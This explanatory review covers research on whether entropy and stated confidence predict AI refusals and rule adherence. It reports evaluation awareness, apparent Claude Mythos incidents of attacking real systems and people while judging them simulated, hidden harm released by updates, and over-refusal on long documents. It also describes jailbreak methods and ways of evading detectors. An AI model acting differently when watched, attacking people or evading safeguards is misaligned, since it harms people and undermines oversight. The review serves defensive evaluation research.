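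With labels based on actual responses, a simpler signal did much worse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to refuse by the log-probability that its response would begin with "I can't". On a balanced sample of refusals and other responses, this measure reached an AUROC of only 0.764. It misses refusals that begin in other ways.

A model's internal activations predict refusal far better. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt. It predicted whether the model would refuse at temperature 0 with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 in all seven models. The mix of plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts probably made the task easier. The classifier also predicts only the temperature-0 response, so a high score doesn't mean the refusal would persist under repeated sampling.

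### Asking a model whether it will refuse

A user without access to probabilities or activations can ask the model whether it will refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such predictions on four models from 2024 and 2025. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful across ten sensitive topics, and each came with two paraphrases. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction.

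Accuracy alone can't separate a model that tells the two outcomes apart poorly from one that simply predicts refusal too often. Gondil therefore used two measures from signal detection theory. A hit is a predicted refusal that occurs, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that doesn't. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

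d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first measure, d′ (d-prime), shows how well the predictions distinguish requests that the model will refuse from those it will answer. It is zero if the model predicts refusal equally often for both. The criterion shows whether the predictions lean towards refusal (negative) or towards answering (positive). GPT-5.2's results correspond to a hit rate of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 8%. Their z values are 1.02 and −1.38, so d′ is 2.40 and the criterion is 0.18, a slight lean towards predicting an answer.

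| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion | Calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

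Llama distinguished the two outcomes about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was much less accurate, because it predicted refusal too often. Its predictions were right 98.9% of the time on requests it almost always refused, but only 68.7% of the time on requests it almost always answered. An operator who had recorded enough of Llama's predictions and responses could correct for this bias. Such a correction would help little if d′ were low, because the predictions would then barely distinguish refusals from answers.

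Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions were right 98.3% of the time at top confidence and, by subtraction, about 80% of the time otherwise, so sending the less confident cases to a person would catch many of the errors. For Llama, the same rule would send the more accurate predictions for review, since its accuracy was 76.3% at top confidence and, by subtraction, about 94% otherwise.

Gondil also reports that 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came at top confidence, and calls the model overconfident. That share is high largely because 87% of all its predictions came at top confidence. Errors were only slightly rarer there than at lower confidence, so the confidence rating did little to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

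### Predictions near the refusal boundary

All four models predicted refusals least accurately on requests that they refused only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell to about 78% on these requests and GPT-5.2's to between 66% and 69%. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered and 0.51 on those it answered most of the time. GPT-5.2 refused 75 of the 300 requests only some of the time, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models.

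Some of this drop is unavoidable. Each request normally had three wordings with one response each, so on a boundary request, two responses had the same outcome and the third differed. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate, so Claude's predictions captured some of the differences between wordings.

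Gondil notes that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. But three responses per request can give only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design would hide most requests whose true refusal rate is near 50%. Each wording also received only one response, so the study can't separate the effect of paraphrasing from that of random sampling. Its results concern models' stated confidence rather than how stable their responses are under repeated sampling.

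Partial refusals affect the results, as they did in Larsen's study. Gondil's main analysis counts a response such as "I can't do X but can do Y" as a refusal. If only full refusals count, accuracy drops by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude models and GPT-5.2 but barely changes for Llama, which rarely gives partial refusals. GPT-5.2 then falls to 56.8%, well below Llama's 79.7%. Determining which model best predicts its own refusals therefore requires a definition of refusal.

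A model may predict its own refusals well without special knowledge of itself, by judging how harmful a request looks and assuming that assistants refuse harmful requests. That would explain why predictions were hardest for weapons, where questions about history and chemistry overlap with dangerous ones. Checking whether another model could predict the same refusals equally well would help separate the two explanations.

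### Declining for lack of evidence

Models also decline to answer when they lack information, which is a different task from refusing a dangerous request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared how the two kinds of refusal work inside open models and concluded that they share a general commitment to refuse but then differ by type. Good calibration on one kind may therefore not carry over to the other.

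In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied refusals for lack of evidence. They started with questions that leading models could answer from a supplied passage, then used language models to alter the question or passage. Some changes left the question answerable, while others made the evidence ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, so the right response was to decline and say what was wrong. The tested models also had to choose one of five confidence levels, the highest meaning at least 90% sure.

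Between 73% and 99% of responses came with the highest confidence, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286, but was right only 68.5% of the time at the highest confidence. GPT-4.1 was the worst, with an ECE of 0.546, and was right 40.6% of the time. Calibration was somewhat better on refusals, where the ECE ranged from 0.226 to 0.519, than on answers, where it ranged from 0.406 to 0.580. Lowering the stated confidence would improve calibration but couldn't help an operator find errors if nearly every response had the same rating.

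Some of this overconfidence is hard to interpret because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. A model could therefore decline correctly and confidently but still be marked wrong. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it identified the right problem in only 54.1% of its correct refusals. It also declined 62.8% of the questions it should have answered.

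Low token entropy often accompanies the refusal of dangerous requests, but it can also accompany a failure to decline requests that lack necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examined a geometry problem with essential information missing. Models with low token entropy confidently filled in the missing premises and solved the problem anyway. After training to abstain in such cases, a model had higher average entropy, especially on tokens about what was missing, and was more likely to decline.

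## Does confident adherence survive reworded, longer or hostile prompts?

Confident adherence often fails when prompts are reworded, lengthened or made hostile. GPT-5 followed the instructions in 95.9% of a benchmark's prompts, but for more than one request in six it followed the original and failed at least one close variant. Four open models refused all of 100 jailbreak prompts, but gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of conversations when the attacks ran over several turns. These uneven losses suggest that models and prompts differ too much in their sensitivity to change for a large confidence margin on one prompt to protect a model on the next.

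### One request in ten versions

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* measured how well success on one prompt carries over to its close variants. Its benchmark, IFEval++, expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine variants. Three variants rephrase the request. Three add an instruction that is compatible with the original ones and doesn't count towards the score. The other three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, or apply the same rule to a different task. For each group,

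reliable@k = 1 if the replies to all k prompts satisfy the scored instructions, and 0 otherwise

A model's score is the average over all groups, so at k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. The table shows four of the 46 models in the study. Each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With three rephrasings | With three added instructions | With three changed details or tasks | All ten |
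|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 had the highest score on all ten prompts, and Qwen3-0.6B lost the largest share of its original score. Every group includes the original prompt, so the gap between the first and last columns is the share of groups in which a model passed the original but failed at least one variant. For GPT-5 that is 17.5%, or about 95 of the 541 groups. Someone who tested only the originals would have counted these as successes. But rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by only 5.5 points, so most of its failures came from variants that changed the request as well as the wording. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may lose less.

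Some of the drop occurs simply because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in only 65.8% of groups. The real figure is higher. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, but the observed figure is 22.2%. Failures must therefore cluster on some requests, while a model handles many others correctly in every version.

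In the study's tests on two Qwen models, stated confidence and prompt perplexity were close to chance at identifying fragile requests in advance, and probes were only moderately useful. The tests pooled prompts from different groups, so they don't show whether any of the three could identify the failing version of a single request.

The models used greedy decoding (temperature 0) by default, so output entropy is close to zero whether the reply follows the instruction or breaks it. Random sampling therefore can't explain most of the failures, though a little randomness may remain for commercial models whose interfaces don't allow greedy decoding. The results show that a model can have almost no output entropy on each of ten similar prompts and still obey the rule on only some of them. However, the low entropy comes from the decoding setting, and the study doesn't report how certain the models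 would have been at temperature 1.

Very small changes to a prompt could alter the outcome. In a pilot experiment, the researchers took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed. Accuracy on the original prompts also didn't determine which models held up best. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the originals but seventh on all ten.

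A few failures may reflect errors in the benchmark, since one language model wrote the variants and another checked them. The checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, which suggests that few bad ones got through, though a single flawed prompt can spoil the result for a whole group of ten.

### More variety, with a check

The study's most effective way to make models more reliable on IFEval++ was to sample several replies at temperature 1 and have a program select one that satisfied the instructions. The improvement did not come from lower entropy. Scores rose steeply with the number of samples and levelled off at about 12. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did with a single greedy reply.

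The comparison favours the small models, which had three attempts and a perfect judge to choose among them. Generating several replies and selecting one is still realistic for word limits and required phrases, because a simple program can check them. No simple program can select the good reply for a rule such as "don't give legal advice", and the extra variety may only produce more violations.

Fine-tuning helped only when the training examples resembled the test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct replies to further variants of IFEval's prompts, and its score on all ten rose steadily, passing 45% after 200 training steps. The same amount of training on general instructions slightly lowered the score. The training prompts excluded exact copies of the test prompts but were variants of the same originals, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

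### More rules and longer documents

Real system prompts often contain dozens of rules, and a model that reliably follows each one alone may not follow them all together. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often a reply satisfied all of them, based on 160 replies per cell.

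| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav describes the rate of perfect replies as zero for every model by 80 rules, but the table shows three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B at 80 rules. At 120 rules, none of the five models produced a perfect reply.

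Claude Sonnet 5's perfect replies fell to zero at 80 rules, a bigger drop than the extra chances to slip would explain. Its score at ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time, if slips are independent. At that rate, it would still write perfect replies to about 60% of prompts with 80 rules. It wrote none in 160 attempts, so the longer list must have made it break individual rules more often, even though the added rules were simple. The required words may also be hard to fit into a short essay. Either way, measuring a model's certainty on each rule separately would not have revealed the problem.

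The position of the rules also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku satisfied by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Layout made little difference to most models. The exception was Gemini, whose share fell by 18.1 points when 40 rules were written as continuous prose instead of a plain list, often because it replied with a fragment of what looked like internal checking instead of an essay.

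Eliav also tested longer prompts by asking questions about an invented world described in up to 512,000 tokens of text. Models recalled facts almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy depended on the model and the layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly in three layouts and 38% in a fourth that contained the same facts.

Refusals to answer rose most sharply as documents grew longer. Some questions contained a statement that the text contradicted, and the right response was to correct it. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000. A model that replies "insufficient information" every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so repeated sampling could make it look most certain on the long documents where it does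 worst. No model ever invented an answer to a question the text didn't cover, but a model that declines nearly everything would also pass that test.

### From the test to real use

When a model moves from testing to deployment, its prompts change even if its rules stay the same. Tests often look artificial, and a model may follow its rules because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may seem more cooperative and honest in a test than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that its release depends on appearing safe.

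The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks this and other obstacles to oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

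A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlights a more telling figure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had done so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

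A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model adheres to a rule 99.9% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 95% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test runs and 5% of real conversations as tests, the violation rate is 0.3% in testing and 4.8% in real use, which is 16 times higher. The entropy of adherence would be 0.03 bits in testing and 0.28 bits in real use, so the test figure, though correct for the test prompts, would be misleading about real conversations.

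Models can also break rules when they suspect they are in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. A model's answer to a question about a rule is therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

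In the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models gained access to real companies' systems. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave better or worse than it would in use, and a single adherence rate from the test isn't enough to tell which. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but they disagree on whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals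 to resolve such questions.

### Why attacks remain possible in theory

Hostile prompts differ from rewordings because an attacker can keep searching for a change that works. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue on statistical grounds that such a change will usually exist, even after safety training. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous subject, and a query, the text that asks for something about it. The attacker can change only the query.

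The argument assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only their probabilities. It also assumes that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and that an attacker can find queries that move the model's output distribution towards harmful answers, up to a distance ε. Su and colleagues count a prompt as a jailbreak if harmful answers to it have a total probability of at least p. They want p to be very small, because an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer.

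Under these assumptions, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where n is the number of possible answers and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probability is over the different models that training might produce, not over repeated attempts on one model. The term a rises with the number of harmful answers w, roughly as

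a ≈ (w − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

The remaining term, γ, is high if training tends to produce models so safe that the attacker can't reach the harmful region from the starting point.

For example, with 101 possible answers, 11 of them harmful, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a is 0 and the bracket after Φ is 2 if we treat the approximation as exact, so Φ is 0.977. With γ = 1, the attacker succeeds at least 97.7% of the time. This lower bound drops to 77% with γ = 10, and with γ = 50 it is negative and guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to make γ large, so the theorem doesn't prove that every well-trained model can be broken. Su and colleagues think the attacker's advantage will persist because harmful answers can take far more forms than developers could match with safe examples.

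The argument assumes that a model can still produce harmful answers after training. This is plausible for common methods, which penalize the model for moving away from the original and so can make an answer's probability tiny but never zero. The argument would not apply to a model that refused every request, but such a model would be useless.

How much protection low entropy gives depends on how one measures the shift an attacker must cause in the model's output probabilities. Su and colleagues allow several measures, including the share of probability that has to move from one answer to another. By that measure, near-perfect certainty makes the attacker's task only slightly harder. Raising the rate of harmful answers to p = 1% means moving 0.9 percentage points if the rate starts at 0.1%, and 1 point if it starts at zero. The difference is much larger in log-odds, where reaching 1% takes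 a shift of 2.3 from a rate of 0.1%, but 9.2 from one in a million. The theorem doesn't establish which measure better reflects the difficulty of a real attack.

### Perfect refusal of plain requests

Experiments in the same paper show that a perfect record on plain requests may reveal little. Su and colleagues trained two versions of an open model, one with ordinary DPO and one with a modified form. Ordinary DPO keeps the model close to the original model's responses to the same harmful prompt, some of which are harmful. The modified form keeps it close to the original model's responses to a version of the prompt that also asks it to follow ethical standards.

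With greedy decoding, which removes sampling randomness, neither version answered any of 100 AdvBench requests put to it directly. Ten attack methods then succeeded on 4% to 61% of the same requests against the ordinary version, with an average of 31%, compared with an average of 23% against the modified version. The difference between the two versions appeared only under attack.

An attack that can succeed may still take a lot of effort. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The effort an attack takes is a more useful measure of robust adherence than whether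 the attack is possible, and estimating that effort requires attempting the attack.

### Consistent results under attack

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) audited six open models and six defences against jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, that read as ordinary, fluent text. They also ran 1,000 conversations per model that spread the attack over four turns while a monitor checked for harm.

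| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded, no defence | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-turn attacks but did worst of the six models on the multi-turn ones. OLMo also refused every single-turn attack, and it refused most of the multi-turn ones. The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Still, four models with identical results on one kind of attack differed widely on another.

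One of the defences, Erase-and-Check, deletes text from the end of a prompt and has a filter judge each shortened version. Its designers assumed that some deletion would remove the hostile part and expose a plainly harmful request. In all 1,800 tests, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict, which was safe in 84.28% of tests and unsafe in 15.72%. The attacks succeeded at the same average rate, 13.16%, whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

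The defence missed attacks even though its verdicts were uniform. Among the 283 tests with only unsafe verdicts, Pratap and colleagues count 91 successful jailbreaks that it missed. A success rate of 13.16% means about 237 successes in total. If successes were counted the same way throughout the audit, the other 146 or so came with unanimous "safe" verdicts. These verdicts are for edited copies of a prompt, not repeated replies to one prompt, so they don't measure output entropy. But any score based on disagreement among them would have been zero in every test, including those where the attack succeeded.

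A second defence, Semantic Smoothing, rewrites each prompt seven times and takes a majority vote on the results. The votes again clustered at or near unanimity, and attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 13.3% without any defence. Rewriting that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves any harmful request in it, so the copies would be expected to agree whether the model refuses or answers. By the audit's calculation, even a unanimous vote among seven copies establishes only that more than 59% of such copies would get the same result.

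Random noise may have made one model less safe. A defence called SmoothLLM changes characters at random in ten copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the responses. With Phi-4, it raised the success rate of attacks from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the noise disturbed the surface features that usually trigger a refusal, which was enough to make a borderline model comply. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time and this was the largest increase in 30 comparisons between a defence and no defence.

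### When the model changes

Developers also update models after testing them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICLR 2026) proves that passing a fixed set of black-box tests, which examine only a model's responses, can't guarantee adherence after an update. Large models have so many parameters that two models with different parameter values can give the same responses to the test prompts but react differently to further training.

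As a toy example, suppose a model's margin, the log-odds that it follows a rule, is the product of two parameters, u and v. In one model both are 2.145, and in another u is 0.046 and v is 100. Both products are 4.6, so both models follow the rule 99% of the time and have the same entropy. A training step of size 0.01 that reduces the margin lowers each parameter by 0.01 times the other. The first model's margin falls to 4.5, and it still follows the rule 98.9% of the time. In the second model, u falls to −0.954 and the margin to about −95, so it breaks the rule practically every time.

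The paper proves that black-box tests can't distinguish a model that will stay robust from one that hides any amount of harmful behaviour, and that a single harmless-looking update can release that behaviour. In its experiments on privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty, language models passed all the standard black-box tests but became severely misaligned after one update. Larger models could hide more harmful behaviour. This doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models. But entropy is calculated from a model's output probabilities before the update, so two models with the same probabilities have the same entropy even if they will react differently to the update. Each new version therefore needs its own tests.

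### How much of this evidence measures entropy?

Very little of this evidence measures output entropy. IFEval++ comes closest because it uses greedy decoding, which makes output entropy nearly zero by design, but it measured the perplexity of prompts and the models' stated confidence, not the entropy of their replies. Eliav and Pratap and colleagues counted successes and failures. Su and colleagues reason about whole output distributions without estimating any from a real model, and the figures on evaluation awareness describe what models considered, not how certain they were.

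Researchers could easily test this directly with an open model. They could sample each original IFEval++ prompt many times at temperature 1, keep the prompts on which the model nearly always follows the instructions, and record the output entropy for each. They could then check whether adherence falls less across the nine variants of the lowest-entropy prompts than across the variants of the others. The same design would work for refusals, with plain harmful requests as the originals and attacks as the variants.

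## Can entropy or confidence detect a jailbreak prompt?

Entropy and confidence can detect some jailbreak prompts, but the measures researchers have tested do badly on certain attacks, models or harmless prompts. In some cases they rank attacks as less suspicious than ordinary requests.

Low entropy can't guarantee that a model will refuse under attack, but an operator who could reliably detect attacks could block them and trust ordinary testing for everything else. Researchers have looked for signs of an attack in the perplexity of the prompt, the model's confidence in the first token of its reply, and the agreement among several sampled replies.

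### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to detect attacks. A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model and blocks it if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. This suits attacks such as GCG, which automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a harmful request when appended to it. The string usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is high. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), Chen, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity filters detect GCG's unreadable prompts slightly better than their own method does.

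Fluent attacks can evade perplexity filters. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that low-perplexity attacks attracted more attention because many defences blocked high-perplexity prompts. When Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on six open models from 2023, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82 for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by repeatedly mutating and recombining them. For handwritten prompts that set a model's instructions against its safety training, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.53, about the same as guessing.

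For Cipher, an attack that puts a request in code, the AUROC was 0.007 to 0.027, meaning the attack had lower perplexity than the harmless prompt in at least 97% of pairs. The prompt is very predictable because it also gives the model examples of coded conversation, always in the same format. A filter that blocked unusually predictable prompts would catch Cipher but miss GCG. Even a filter that blocked both unusually high and unusually low perplexity would miss an attack written in ordinary prose.

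An attacker can also hide gibberish in a long prompt, because perplexity averages over the whole text. Suppose a 20-token request, each token with probability 0.2, is followed by 20 tokens of gibberish, each with probability 0.001. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 71. If the request is 200 tokens long, the same gibberish raises the perplexity only from 5 to about 8. Scoring short stretches separately would solve this, but it would give every harmless prompt more chances to exceed the threshold.

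Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) note in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that false alarms are already a weakness of these filters. A harmless list of part numbers or fragment of code can be as hard to predict as an attack.

### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues looked at the model's reply instead. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), flags a prompt if the reply's most probable first token has a probability below a threshold. They expected attacks to lower this probability for two reasons. Some attacks create a conflict between safety training and an instruction to answer. Others put the request in a form that safety training didn't cover, such as a code.

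The difference was often too small to use, so they added two steps. First, they put a short sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt. This raised first-token confidence more on harmless prompts than on attacks. They attribute this to jailbreak prompts taking up much of the model's attention, which leaves the added sentence with less influence. An analysis of which words influenced the first token in one model, Vicuna 7B, supported this explanation.

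The second step is to raise or lower the temperature before reading the probability. Temperature can change which of two prompts the model looks more confident on, because the top probability depends on all the logits. In an example from the paper, one prompt gives three tokens logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the model looks more confident on the second prompt. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.58, so it looks more confident on the first. Higher temperatures reduce confidence most when the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, a pattern Chen and colleagues say is typical of attacks. They chose the temperature using training data that included attacks.

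Here is the AUROC with and without each step:

| Attack and model | Confidence alone | Temperature only | Added sentence only | Both (FJD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco 7B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cipher, Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cipher, Vicuna 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
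| Cipher, Guanaco 7B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Confidence alone detected jailbreak prompts well on Llama 2 but not on the other two models. Vicuna was more confident on the AutoDAN attack than on the harmless prompt in 84% of pairs. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a particular harmful reply likely, so a successful search can result in high confidence at the start of the reply.

Low confidence probably signals indecision more than danger. Confidence is high whether a model is certain to answer or certain to refuse, so FJD would detect an attack that partly works but could miss one that works completely.

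Most of FJD's improvement comes from the added sentence, so the method largely measures how that sentence affects the reply. A later version replaces the sentence with a learned one, trained to make the first token nearly certain on harmless prompts and maximally uncertain on attacks. This raised the AUROC to between 0.97 and 1.00 on AutoDAN, and to between 0.88 and 0.99 on Cipher, which was not in the training data. First-token confidence in this version is the output of a trained classifier, so it is a poor measure of how certain the model would be without the learned sentence.

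FJD adds very little running time. On one set of prompts, Llama 2 took 396 seconds with it and 394 without it. But an attacker with full access to the model and the detector can get around it. When Chen and colleagues designed an attack on Vicuna 7B with FJD in place, FJD's AUROC fell to 0.48. It detected attacks much better when they were designed in the same way on other models and then transferred to Vicuna, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90.

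### Free Jailbreak Detection in other hands

FJD did much worse when other researchers tested it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, compared detectors that had no jailbreak prompts to learn from, as happens when an operator faces a new attack. They used three attacks, three sets of requests and three models, with about as many harmless prompts as jailbreak prompts.

FJD's average accuracy was 75.8% on Llama 3 8B, 50.8% on Vicuna 7B and 55.6% on Mistral 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. On Llama 3 alone, accuracy was 91.3% for one combination of attack and requests and 48.1% for another.

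These figures aren't directly comparable with the original AUROCs because accuracy depends on the threshold. A detector that ranks prompts well can still score 50% if its threshold is badly set. Lin and colleagues were also comparing FJD with their own detector, which averaged 90% to 96%. But an operator has to choose a threshold too, usually without examples of the next attack, so the lower figures may be closer to what FJD would achieve in use.

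### Entropy inside the model

Nikolenko and colleagues measured entropy while a model was still processing the prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. The researchers applied the logit lens at eight layers and computed the token entropy at every position in the prompt.

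They then compared two summaries of the entropies at a given layer. One is their level, such as the average or the maximum. The other is their trend, meaning whether entropy rises or falls from the start of the prompt to the end. For example, entropies of 4, 3, 3.5, 2 and 1 at five successive positions trend downward, and the same values in reverse trend upward, but both series average 2.7.

Two of the trend measures distinguish the first series from the reversed one. Monotonicity is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the first series scores 3/4 and the reversed one 1/4. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises, minus the share in which it falls. In the first series, entropy rises in one pair and falls in nine, so τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. In the reversed series, τ is 0.8.

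The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak, a safety research dataset. A separate test used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the average AUROC at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary harmless prompts | Kendall's τ, ordinary harmless prompts | Monotonicity, look-alike harmless prompts | Kendall's τ, look-alike harmless prompts |
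|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.347 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.436 | 0.320 |

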